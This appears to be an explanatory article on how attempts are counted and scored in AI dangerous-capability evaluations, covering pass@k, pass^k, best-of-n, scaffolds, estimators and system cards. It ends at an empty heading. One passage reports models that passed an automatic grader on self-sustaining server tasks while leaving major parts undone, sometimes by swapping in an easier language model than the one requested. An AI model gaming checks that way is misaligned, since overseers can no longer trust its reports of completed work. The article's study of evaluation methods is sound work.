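# Single tries, best-of-n and pass@k: how attempts are counted in dangerous capability reports

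## Why the number of tries changes a hazard score

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working with dangerous viruses. Testers cannot let a model commit the harmful act, so they give it substitute tasks, such as hacking exercises on isolated machines or written questions about laboratory work. A hazard benchmark is a fixed set of these tasks, and a model's score on it is usually a single percentage.

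*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers need to know both what harm a model can do and how inclined it is to do it before they can decide responsibly about training, releasing and securing it. Dangerous capability tests cover only what the model can do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm, and more dangerous when it makes the harm faster, larger, better hidden or more reliable. The number of tries matters because of reliability. A model that breaks into a system once in twenty attempts and one that breaks in every time both have the skill, but the second would be much more useful to an attacker.

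Developers publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compares several companies' cards in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and says that such reports describe how developers build, evaluate and deploy their systems. Anthropic (2026) also condenses its cards into short summaries of capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards. Some companies call their equivalent a "technical report" or "preparedness report". Few outsiders see the test runs, so most must rely mainly on the published percentages.

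Those percentages inform decisions about safeguards. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds, which are scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability level that calls for stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 55.78% on a set of virology questions with a threshold of 31%, which is about what a human expert at the 80th percentile would score.

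### What the model has to do

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking exercise in which a secret text string, the flag, is hidden in a deliberately flawed system. The model gets a description, some starting files and a command line, and must find the flaw, exploit it and submit the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 such challenges from four professional-level competitions. In one of them, the target is a login page that requires a one-time code. The files reveal a username and password, and a programming error lets an attacker bypass the code. A program compares the submitted string with the correct one and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest challenge and almost 25 hours for the hardest.

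OpenAI uses 322 virology troubleshooting questions that PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed. Each question presents a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six human experts averaged 22.1%.

Capture-the-flag tasks and multiple-select questions are both marked right or wrong. Someone who retrieves a flag can usually see that the attack worked, but after ticking five statements out of eight, they can't tell whether the answer is right until it is marked against the key.

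### Why the same task can go either way

To write text, a language model computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how a setting called temperature affects the draw. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the output is deterministic. At higher temperatures, it sometimes takes less likely tokens, so the same prompt produces different text from one run to the next. The difference may be as small as a renamed variable or as large as a different method of solving the problem.

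On a long task, such differences build up. A model may open the right file first and find the leaked password within a minute. On another run, the same model may start with the network, follow a false lead and run out of time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents, kept the task and the database identical across runs. Only the sampled messages of the agent and a simulated customer varied, which was enough to make the same agent succeed on some runs and fail on others.

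Each task therefore has a success probability, written p, which is the chance that one attempt succeeds. An attempt, or rollout, is one independent run of the model on the task, from a fresh start to a final result. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) simulate language models as sets of biased coins, with a separate probability for each question. Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from repeated runs. This probability also depends on the set-up, and a better prompt, more tools or more time can raise it. For that reason, OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

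The probability p that a single try succeeds can vary widely within one benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, includes three short programming problems from the same test set. A single sample from the model solved them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

### One model, three tasks, five kinds of score

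An invented benchmark has three tasks. A model's p is 0.9 on the easy task, 0.3 on the medium one and 0.05 on the hard one. In what follows, only the way attempts are counted changes.

Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Here it is the mean of the three probabilities, 41.7%. The "1" means that each attempt is scored separately as a success or failure. A tester may still run each task many times to estimate pass@1 accurately.

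Pass@k is the expected share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model's chance of solving a task on one attempt is p, its chance of failing ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10. For the hard task, p is 0.05, so the chance of ten failures is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and the chance of at least one success is about 40%.

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the expected share of tasks that a model solves in all k attempts. If the model has a chance p of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of solving it in all k is p to the power of k. Yao and colleagues proposed this score because a customer service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time, and pass@k does not measure that consistency.

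| Task | p (one attempt) | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | almost 1 | 0.349 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.972 | 0.000006 |
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.401 | almost 0 |
| **Score** | **pass@1: 41.7%** | **pass@10: 79.1%** | **pass^10: 11.6%** |

The highest of these scores is almost seven times the lowest. The model would cross an indicative threshold of 50% on pass@10 but not on pass@1 or pass^10. The scores also depend on different tasks. Nearly all of the rise from pass@1 to pass@10 comes from the middling and hard tasks, on which the model usually fails. Pass^10 comes entirely from the easy task, and even there, a model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt succeeds on all ten only about a third of the time.

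Pass@k and pass^k are equal at k = 1 and diverge as k grows. With 100 attempts per task, the hypothetical model reaches a pass@100 of 99.8%. As k approaches infinity, pass@k counts every task the model has any chance of solving, while pass^k counts only the tasks it never fails. A large enough k can therefore make almost any model look capable if the developer reports pass@k, or incapable if the developer reports pass^k.

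Best-of-n is a looser term. The model produces n outputs, and the tester counts only the best one, chosen either by a selector or by its mark. On the invented benchmark, best-of-10 would be 79.1%, the same as pass@10, if the selector always recognised a correct output, and 41.7%, the same as pass@1, if it picked at random. Most real selectors fall between the two. Chen and colleagues measured the gap on a version of Codex with extra training, which solved 37.7% of their problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when they kept the sample to which the model gave the highest average token probability, and 77.5% when they kept whichever sample passed the tests. Best-of-n also works for tasks with partial credit, where the tester takes the highest mark among the n attempts at each task.

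Consensus@k (or cons@k) needs no selector. The model answers the question k times and the tester marks only its most common answer. The score depends on how often the wrong answers match each other. Suppose that the three invented tasks are questions and that a tie counts as a failure. If no two wrong answers are alike, two correct answers out of ten are enough to win the vote, and consensus@10 is about 65%. If the model makes the same mistake every time it goes wrong, the correct answer needs six votes, and the score drops to about 35%, which is below pass@1. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, an older model, reported a score of 69% consensus@10 on a set of biology troubleshooting questions.

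### Where pass@k came from

Pass@k began as a way to score computer-written programs. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for translating pseudocode, a line-by-line sketch of a program in ordinary language, into working code. The system searched through many possible translations and used test cases to find one that ran correctly. It succeeded 25.6% of the time with only its top translation and 44.7% of the time when allowed up to 100 compilations.

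Chen and colleagues took pass@k from that work and popularised it. They wrote HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems with automatic tests, and supplied a steadier formula for estimating the score. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. They argued for counting this way because real programming involves repeated tries and bug fixes, which drawing many samples roughly imitates. They explained that pass@k is the result of having an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples.

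The score suits short programs because 100 attempts cost little to produce and tests show which ones work. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the model. Jiang and colleagues point out that attempts are more expensive with agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools. One run may take dozens of tool calls, use considerable time and money, and leave an environment that someone must reset. An engineer who uses such an agent at work runs it once and needs it to succeed.

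Some hazard benchmarks meet these conditions better than others. A CTF challenge comes close to the programming case, because the flag confirms success and the model can fail any number of times on the practice machine, although this may not be possible on a real network. Virology questions fit less well, because someone who asks a model the same laboratory question ten times and gets seven different answers can test them only by doing the experiment. A pass@10 score on such questions would give the model credit for a right answer that the user could not pick out from the wrong ones.

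### Picking a count and knowing which one it was

When a developer runs several attempts per task, the choice of which score to headline can change a model's ranking. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides an example. Reflection ran its open-weight model Beam and 12 other models three times on each item of its biology tests. On a ten-item design task, Beam succeeded in 23 of its 28 completed attempts, a pass@1 of 82.1%, which ranked eleventh. It also solved every item at least once, so its pass@3 was 100%, tied with ten other models. On another task, scored from zero to one, Beam averaged 27.9% and again ranked eleventh, but its best-of-3 score of 51.6% ranked fifth. Reflection concluded that the model could produce relatively strong solutions, but not consistently. Readers need both scores to see this, and the report gives both.

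Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts attempts differently for different hazards. Meta reports pass@10 for hacking because the challenges end in clear success or failure, often have several solutions, and represent situations in which an attacker gets more than one chance. For chemistry and biology, it reports averages. Clear success or failure can hardly explain the difference, since Meta's multiple-choice biology questions are also marked right or wrong. The attacker's repeated chances are a stronger reason, but whether that reason applies to biology depends on the consequences of a failed try there.

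The choice matters just as much to someone comparing results across publications. Meta gave its model ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench challenges, and the model solved ten challenges at least once, for a score of 25%. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, draws on the same benchmark but averages over three runs, with up to three flag submissions in each. Comparing Cybench scores from the two publications therefore means comparing the best of ten attempts with the average of three runs.

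## Deciding what counts as one attempt

A score such as pass@10 gives the number of attempts but not what counts as one attempt. The hard task from the invented benchmark has a 5% chance of success per try and a pass@10 of about 40%. Suppose the testing software restarts the model from scratch after each failure, up to six tries in all, and records the whole sequence as one attempt. The success rate per attempt is then 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%, and ten such attempts produce at least one success about 95% of the time. A developer could truthfully report either 40% or 95% as pass@10.

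Most of the choices that determine the size of an attempt are made in the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its task. The US and British governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describe a simple scaffold in their joint test of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with a command, which the software runs in an isolated environment before adding the output to the record. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or uses up its allowance.

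### Limits on turns, time and tokens

For its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) gave the model 12 attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. That same month, US AISI gave a pre-release version of o1 ten attempts at each Cybench challenge and limited each attempt to 100 messages, with one tool call per message. The values of k are close, but the attempts differ in length. If each of OpenAI's rounds also allows one tool call, a model that needs 80 calls to reach a flag will fail all 12 attempts under OpenAI's limit but could pass all ten under US AISI's.

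US AISI also measured how its message limit affected scores. It calculated a pass@1 score for every limit up to 100 messages, counting a run as successful only if it had succeeded within that limit. As the limit rose, o1 kept solving more challenges after the other models had largely levelled off, so a tighter limit would have hidden part of its lead.

The limit on a run can also differ between models in the same comparison. In 2025, METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, gave two DeepSeek-R1 models 8 million tokens per run and the other DeepSeek and Qwen models 2 million. Its preliminary analysis suggested that a higher budget would not help much, except for Qwen2.5-72B, which METR had trouble running for longer because the connection to the model was unreliable.

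A generous time limit makes little difference if a model stops early. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a post by METR researchers on the blog joelbkr, cites PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours to improve a small language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

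Some attempts end without an answer, and the tester has to decide whether to count them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, OpenAI gave o1 five attempts at each bug and averaged only those that produced a non-empty patch. It marked a bug as failed if all five attempts produced no patch. If two of the five attempts produce a patch and one of those patches works, this method gives 50%, while counting every attempt gives 20%. Counting the two attempts that Beam did not complete as failures would lower Reflection AI's 82.1% on the biology design task to 76.7%.

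### Corrections and feedback

The agents in the US AISI and UK AISI test submitted their work through a tool called "check solution". On most tasks, submitting an answer ended the run, whether it was right or wrong. On tasks where a user could easily tell if the work was done, the agent could keep trying until it found a correct solution or ran out of time. An attempt at one of these tasks could therefore include several wrong answers and still count as a success.

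How much a second submission helps depends on the kind of answer. Nobody can guess a long random flag, so extra submissions mostly help a model that has found a decoy or made a formatting mistake. On a four-option question, a second submission raises the success rate of blind guessing from 25% to 50%.

A model that can test its work before submitting has much the same advantage. OpenAI's job-interview coding problems come with unit tests, short programs that check whether the code works. OpenAI reported pass@128 on these problems, reasoning that someone could test all 128 solutions and submit only those that passed. On SWE-bench Verified the tests are hidden, as they would be for an engineer fixing a new bug, so OpenAI used pass@1. But if a scaffold let the model write and test 128 solutions to an interview problem within one run, the score would be close to pass@128 but reported as pass@1.

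Automatic checks also make mistakes. OpenAI asked models to set up servers and do other work that an AI system would need to sustain itself. Some runs passed the automatic grader, but when OpenAI staff read the transcripts, they found that major parts of each task were missing. In several runs, the model had used an easier language model instead of the one requested. OpenAI did not count these runs as passes. If nobody reads the transcripts, each extra try adds another chance of a false pass.

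### Selection inside a run

METR tested an earlier version of o1 for the same system card. With a simple scaffold, o1 appeared to do worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on METR's tasks. METR then changed the scaffold in several ways, including choosing among six options at each step. With these changes, o1 beat Sonnet's score on the simple scaffold and performed about as well as people who had two hours per task. Because METR made the changes together, the result does not show how much the selection contributed.

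A 50-step run on such a scaffold involves about 300 proposed actions and still counts as one attempt. Small gains at each step compound. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task in 12% of runs. Raising the rate per step to 95% through selection would increase that to 36%.

The gain depends on how well the selector recognises a good step. METR tried a similar method on RE-Bench, its 2024 set of seven machine learning research tasks, by having a model both propose and rate next steps. METR's Neev Parikh said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, that the method hadn't worked well and that METR had dropped it.

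An attempt can also contain more than one agent. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a budget of 100 agents for each of 12 long tasks, ranging from formal proofs to software exploits. On ten of the tasks, ten teams of ten, with only the best team's result kept, beat 100 agents each working alone. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. The same 100 agents could therefore appear in a report as best-of-100, best-of-10 or a single attempt.

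### One long run or many short ones

A tester with a fixed time budget can spend it on one long run or divide it among several short ones and keep the best result. METR divided the budget this way in RE-Bench, the best-known early example. Eight hours could be 16 half-hour runs or four two-hour runs, each started independently from scratch, and METR scored the best one. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Parikh said that starting over 16 times did much better than one eight-hour run for every model tested. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half-hour runs, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, did best with two-hour runs, though the two models used different scaffolds.

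Parikh's explanation was that the agents of 2024 were unreliable over long periods, so it was better to restart them than to let them continue. He also pointed out that someone who uses the best of 16 runs has to pay for all 16, and that each restart discards whatever the agent learned in the previous run.

METR's graph extended to 64 hours, although no person or agent worked for more than eight hours at a time. To get the human score at 64 hours, METR repeatedly drew eight eight-hour results at random from its pool of participants, took the best result from each draw, and averaged them. The agents' scores at 64 hours came close to the human score at eight hours, but the agents used far more computing time.

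Taking the best of several runs suits RE-Bench because an agent can usually see its score while it works. The joelbkr post notes that a single run typically levelled off with time, while the best score kept rising as METR added more runs. It adds that a scaffold could carry out the short runs one after another and submit the best result. The same work would then count as one attempt, and the graph would no longer show the levelling-off.

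Later studies complicate the case for short runs. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) made agents work longer by giving them another instruction each time they tried to stop. Accuracy often rose at first, then stalled or fell, and agents failed some tasks on a larger budget that they had solved on a smaller one. More parallel runs raised pass@k, but the agents often failed to identify which of their answers was correct.

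In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) compared long runs with restarts. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into a small space, and tracked the best solution so far. They needed to know how much restarting alone would achieve. If every run is an independent draw from the same distribution, the best of ten runs beats one further run ten times out of 11, since each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, odds of ten to one correspond to a 400-point lead. Restarting therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, whatever the task.

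At first, continuing was a better use of tokens than starting again for several of the agents. Later, starting again would have been better for all of them. For the model Kimi K2.7 on one packing problem, the change came at about 38 million tokens, which suggested splitting a budget of 100 million into three runs. Three runs beat one long run by 264 points and ten short runs by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons respectively.

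The turning point varied between tasks, and a benchmark's overall curve did not predict where it fell for an individual problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and finds it increasingly hard to abandon. A developer who tests only one run length may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with the same budget.

### The highest score across model versions

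During training, developers save copies of a model, called snapshots. They may also keep a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview states that its results come from the final snapshot with safeguards unless otherwise noted. One exception is the automated biology tests, which Anthropic ran on several snapshots, with and without safeguards. It reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum ability. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities, took longer, so Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot with comparable automated scores.

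OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale in the o1 card, where a chart of agentic tasks shows the higher of the pass rates with and without safety training.

Taking the highest score among several versions of a model is best-of-n applied to models instead of answers, and it pushes scores upward even when the versions are equally capable. Suppose a developer tests five snapshots on 100 questions, and each snapshot has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. Their measured scores will vary around 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the highest of the five will average about 56%. If the indicative threshold is 55%, any given snapshot has an 18% chance of reaching it, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the five will.

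With ten snapshots the average maximum rises to about 58%, and with five snapshots and 400 questions it falls to about 53%. Choosing the best snapshot raises the score much less than pass@k does, because the developer has to use one snapshot's whole test result and cannot combine correct answers from several. If the developer counted every question that at least one of the five snapshots answered correctly, the score would be about 97%.

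Snapshots differ in ability, so some of the increase from reporting the highest score across them may be real. To measure how much, a developer can choose the best snapshot from one set of runs and report its score on a new set. For a decision about safeguards, a maximum that is slightly too high errs on the side of caution. It is a bigger problem when comparing models, because a developer who tests more snapshots will tend to report higher scores. The highest scores on two tests may also come from different snapshots, in which case no single snapshot achieved both.

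Even neighbouring rows of a table can summarise attempts differently. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, reproduces Anthropic's results on automated research tasks. These include the best speed-up on one task (399 times), the average speed-up on another (52 times), the highest score on a third and the pass rate on a fourth.

### A checklist for reading an attempt

- How many turns, hours and tokens could one run use, and did the models use them? If many runs stopped at the limit, a longer run might have scored higher.
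- Did the tester count runs that crashed, refused or returned nothing? If not, recalculate the score with all the runs that started.
- How many answers could the model submit in one run, and did it learn whether they were wrong?
- Could the model see the tests or its own score while working? If so, pass@1 may already include many tries.
- Did the scaffold choose among several options, restart the model or run several agents? The total number of tokens is then a better guide to effort than k.
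- Who or what picked the best result, and would a real attacker be able to do the same?
- Which snapshot produced the score, and did it have safeguards? If the score is a maximum, look for the number of versions tested and the size of the test.

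## Computing a score from repeated runs

A tester runs each task n times and counts c successes. Pass@1 is c divided by n, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k takes more care to compute, because testers often run a task more than k times. For example, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports pass@12 from 16 runs of each capture-the-flag challenge.

### The standard estimator

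The usual formula comes from Chen and colleagues. For a single task it is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. C(n, k) counts every possible group of k runs, and C(n − c, k) counts the groups that contain only failures. The formula therefore gives the chance that k runs, picked at random from the n, include at least one success. The benchmark's score is the average of this chance over all tasks. (Pass^k has a matching formula, which counts the groups made up entirely of successes.)

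If a model succeeds once in 16 runs, its pass@1 is 6.25%. There are 1,820 ways to pick 12 of the 16 runs, and 455 of them leave out the success, so pass@12 is 75%. A quicker way to calculate this is to divide 12 by 16, because a random pick of 12 runs has a 12 in 16 chance of including the successful one.

The "plug-in" formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is biased because it treats c/n as the true success probability p, when c/n is only an estimate and its errors do not cancel out. For the same task, the formula gives about 54%, which would be correct if p were exactly 1/16. The table shows the results for a tester who runs many tasks 16 times each when p is 1/16 on all of them, so that the true pass@12 is 53.9%.

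| Successes in 16 runs | Share of tasks | Standard estimator | Plug-in formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 75% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 95% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 99.3% | 91.7% |
| 4 or more | 1.5% | almost 100% | 97% or more |
| **Average** | | **53.9%** | **42.5%** |

The standard estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is too high on some tasks and too low on others but correct on average. The plug-in formula averages 11 points too low in this example. Chen and colleagues found that it still underestimates even when n is more than five times k. With 80 runs per task, its average here would be about 51%, so a developer who moved from 16 runs to 80 would report a gain of nine points for an unchanged model.

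Chen and colleagues used 200 runs per task for values of k up to 100, so the formula can involve numbers as large as C(200, 100), which has 59 digits. Software avoids such numbers by multiplying together one fraction for each success. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design code, includes a version a few lines long. With 16 runs and k = 12, the first success contributes 1 − 12/16, or 0.25, and a second contributes 1 − 12/15, or 0.2. Their product is 0.05, and subtracting it from 1 gives the 95% in the table. When a task has fewer than k failures, the function returns 1, because every group of k runs must then contain a success.

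Extra runs make the score steadier. If a tester runs a task exactly 12 times, its pass@12 can only be 0% or 100%. In the example above, the standard deviation of one task's score is about 50 points with 12 runs and 41 points with 16. Even with 16 runs, k is fairly close to n, and Hariri and colleagues warn that pass@k varies most when the two are close and that rankings based on it become unstable.

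### What the estimator assumes

The n runs have to be independent attempts at the whole task. Jiang and colleagues found benchmark code that breaks this rule by setting n to the number of unit tests in a single run and c to the number of tests passed. An agent that passes four of ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes two of five gets 100%, although neither has completed the task. On their simulated benchmark, the faulty version gave three agents an average score of 97%, compared with 4% under the correct version.

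Milder violations of the independence assumption cause less error. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) introduces PlanSearch, which produces many candidate programs in one connected search, and acknowledges that the estimator may be slightly biased for such candidates. The result still gives the chance that k candidates drawn at random from the existing set include a correct one, but it may not predict how a new search would perform.

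One batch of n runs can supply every score from pass@1 to pass@n, but the best settings differ between scores. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied answers help more when k is large. A developer who runs everything at a single temperature will therefore understate at least one of these scores.

### "The best set of rollouts"

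OpenAI's description of its GPT-5.2 hacking test is unclear about how the score was calculated. OpenAI ran 16 rollouts per challenge, "recording the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts". *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the card for a later model, repeats the phrase.

The standard estimator averages over all 1,820 possible groups of 12 runs from the 16, so it doesn't pick a best set. If OpenAI instead kept the 12 best runs, a challenge with one success would score 100%, because the successful run would always be among those kept. The result would be pass@16, even though it would be labeled pass@12.

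"Set" might also mean a whole batch of 16. OpenAI says it tried several ways of prompting and equipping its models, so it may have run a batch with each and reported the highest-scoring batch. In that case the figure could be a correctly computed pass@12, but selecting the best batch would raise it, just as taking the maximum over snapshots does.

Keeping the best 12 runs adds 25 points to the standard estimate for a challenge with one success, five points for a challenge with two, and nothing for a challenge with five or more. On average over repeated tests, pass@16 can exceed pass@12 by at most 10.5 points, and it reaches that limit only if the model's chance of success is about 7% on every challenge. The gain from choosing among batches has no such limit, because it depends on how many batches there were and how much they differed. Readers could calculate the score themselves from a table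 listing n and c for each challenge.

OpenAI words its cyber range test more clearly. A model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds, which is pass@16.

### Success rates under a pass@10 heading

A table in OpenAI's o1 system card covers biology tasks such as finding the Ebola genome in a public database or placing a DNA order. Each column covers one task and is headed "pass@10", but the caption describes the figures as success rates over ten rollouts.

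The entries show that the caption is more accurate than the heading. With ten runs of one task, pass@10 must be either 0% or 100%, yet the table contains values of 10%, 17%, 20% and 83%. A version of GPT-4o with extra training scores 10% on one task. If that means one success in ten runs, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is 100%. A reader who trusted the heading would think the model had a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, which implies a success rate of about 1% per try, roughly a tenth of the measured rate.

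The 17% and 83% do not fit ten runs either. They match one and five successes out of six, so some cells may be based on fewer runs than stated in the caption.

The same arithmetic can check other reports. When n equals k, a benchmark's pass@k must be a whole number of tasks divided by the total. US AISI and UK AISI report a pass@10 of 45% for o1 on Cybench, or 18 of the 40 challenges. Its pass@1 of 35%, from the same 400 runs, is about 140 successes. So o1 succeeded in nearly eight runs out of ten, on average, on the 18 challenges it solved at least once.

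### Variation between runs and between tasks

Any of these scores would change somewhat if the tester repeated the evaluation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently between runs, from data noise, which arises because the benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it could have used. The total variance is the sum of the two, and averaging over more runs reduces only the prediction noise.

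Suppose a tester draws 40 tasks at random from a large pool with equal shares of the three kinds in the invented benchmark from earlier, which have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05. With one run per task, the variance of each result is 0.243, of which 0.127 comes from differences between tasks and 0.116 from differences between runs. The standard error of pass@1 is then 7.8 percentage points. Ten runs per task reduce it to 5.9 points. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 5.6 points, so the tester would need more tasks to get below that.

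OpenAI calculates 95% confidence intervals for its pass@1 scores with a bootstrap. The software randomly draws from the runs recorded for each problem, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. It does this many times, and the spread of the recomputed scores gives the interval. Because the problems stay fixed, the interval includes prediction noise but not data noise. For the 40-task example with ten runs each, the interval would be about plus or minus 3 points, although the full uncertainty is closer to plus or minus 12.

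OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.2 card that the bootstrap can understate uncertainty on very small datasets, especially when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. In the extreme case, where all 16 runs on a problem fail, every bootstrap round draws only failures and gives zero, so the interval has no width. The corresponding passage in the GPT-5.4 card omits the warning.

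US AISI and UK AISI calculated their standard errors from the spread of scores across tasks, which reflects both kinds of noise. For o1's score of 45% on Cybench, the standard error is about eight percentage points. The best comparison model scored 35%, so o1's ten-point lead is only slightly larger than the standard error of its score alone.

The opposite mistake is to treat every run as a separate task. In the 40-task example, counting the 400 results as independent would give a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 5.9. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a post on the engineering blog of the job site Indeed, describes repeated outputs for the same input as clustered data because they are correlated, and also recommends a bootstrap. A bootstrap that draws whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together, accounts for the differences between tasks.

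Wang notes that accounting for prediction noise is enough when only the particular questions matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public. Hazard benchmarks represent a much wider range of attacks or experiments, so a statement about a model's general ability should account for both kinds of noise.

Comparing two models is easier than measuring one if they attempt the same tasks. Similar models tend to do badly on the same tasks, so subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task (pairing) removes much of the data noise. Wang calculates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, a difference between two models that each solve about half must reach 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing and with one run per problem. With pairing and many runs, two to four points are enough.

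### Bayesian estimates

Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success probability p. The tester starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p is before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the estimate after c successes in n runs is (c + 1)/(n + 2). One success in 16 runs gives 11.1%.

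The method also gives a credible interval, a range that contains p with a stated probability. For one success in 16, the 95% interval runs from about 1.5% to 29%, which corresponds to a 16% to 98% chance of at least one success in 12 tries. The standard estimator gives 75%, which is reasonable to include in an average over many tasks but is a very imprecise estimate for that one task.

With this flat prior, the Bayesian estimate ranks models in the same order as pass@1, so its main benefit is the interval. Hariri and colleagues advise against naming a winner when two models' intervals overlap. In one simulation, two models had true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. The ranking was correct 84% of the time with 80 runs per question and 95% of the time with about 200.

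They also tested how many runs it took for a ranking of 11 real models to settle. On one set of mathematics competition problems, the Bayesian ranking needed about 44 runs per question on average, against about 70 for the best version of pass@k. But they judged every method by how soon its ranking matched the one pass@1 gave after 80 runs, which favours a method that always agrees with pass@1.

Pass@k can rank models differently from pass@1. The PlanSearch paper gives a hypothetical case in which one model solves three problems with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 per attempt, and another with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first model's pass@1 is 53% and the second's is 13%, but with 20 attempts the first scores 67% and the second 84%. The second model is therefore more useful to an attacker who can keep trying, and measuring pass@1 more precisely would not show this.

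The choice of prior also matters more for pass@k than for pass@1. After 16 failures in 16 runs, the flat prior gives an average of 5.6% for p, but a 41% chance of at least one success in the next 12 tries. That would be a serious overestimate on a benchmark full of tasks far beyond the model. Hariri and colleagues allow testers to build the prior from an earlier model's results instead. In their simulations, this improved rankings when there were few new runs, but using too much old data made rankings worse as new runs accumulated.

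### When every run fails

If a task has no successes in n runs, the standard estimator gives a pass@k of 0%, whatever k is. A tester can still put an upper limit on p, the chance of success on each run, by finding the value at which all n runs would fail 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all failed | Upper limit on p | One success in every |
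|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3.9 tries |
| 12 | 22% | 4.5 tries |
| 16 | 17% | 5.9 tries |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.5 tries |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 tries |

For larger n, the limit is close to 3/n. Like the estimator, it assumes the runs are independent, and it applies only to the set-up the tester used.

Pooling tasks gives a tighter limit, but on the average success rate across tasks rather than the rate on each one. If a model fails all 16 runs on each of 20 tasks, the 320 failures put its average success rate on those tasks below about 0.9%. Any one of the 20 could still have a success rate of 17%, so the low average is little reassurance to a tester worried about the single attack that works.

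A model may also fail a scenario by chance. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of OpenAI's 15 cyber range scenarios, and OpenAI called this a step down from the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed 12. The two models differed on only one scenario, which required getting past a firewall. If both had a 5% chance of success per trial on that scenario, each would have a 56% chance of passing it, and about half the time only one of them would pass.

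## Reading OpenAI's system cards, 2024 to 2026

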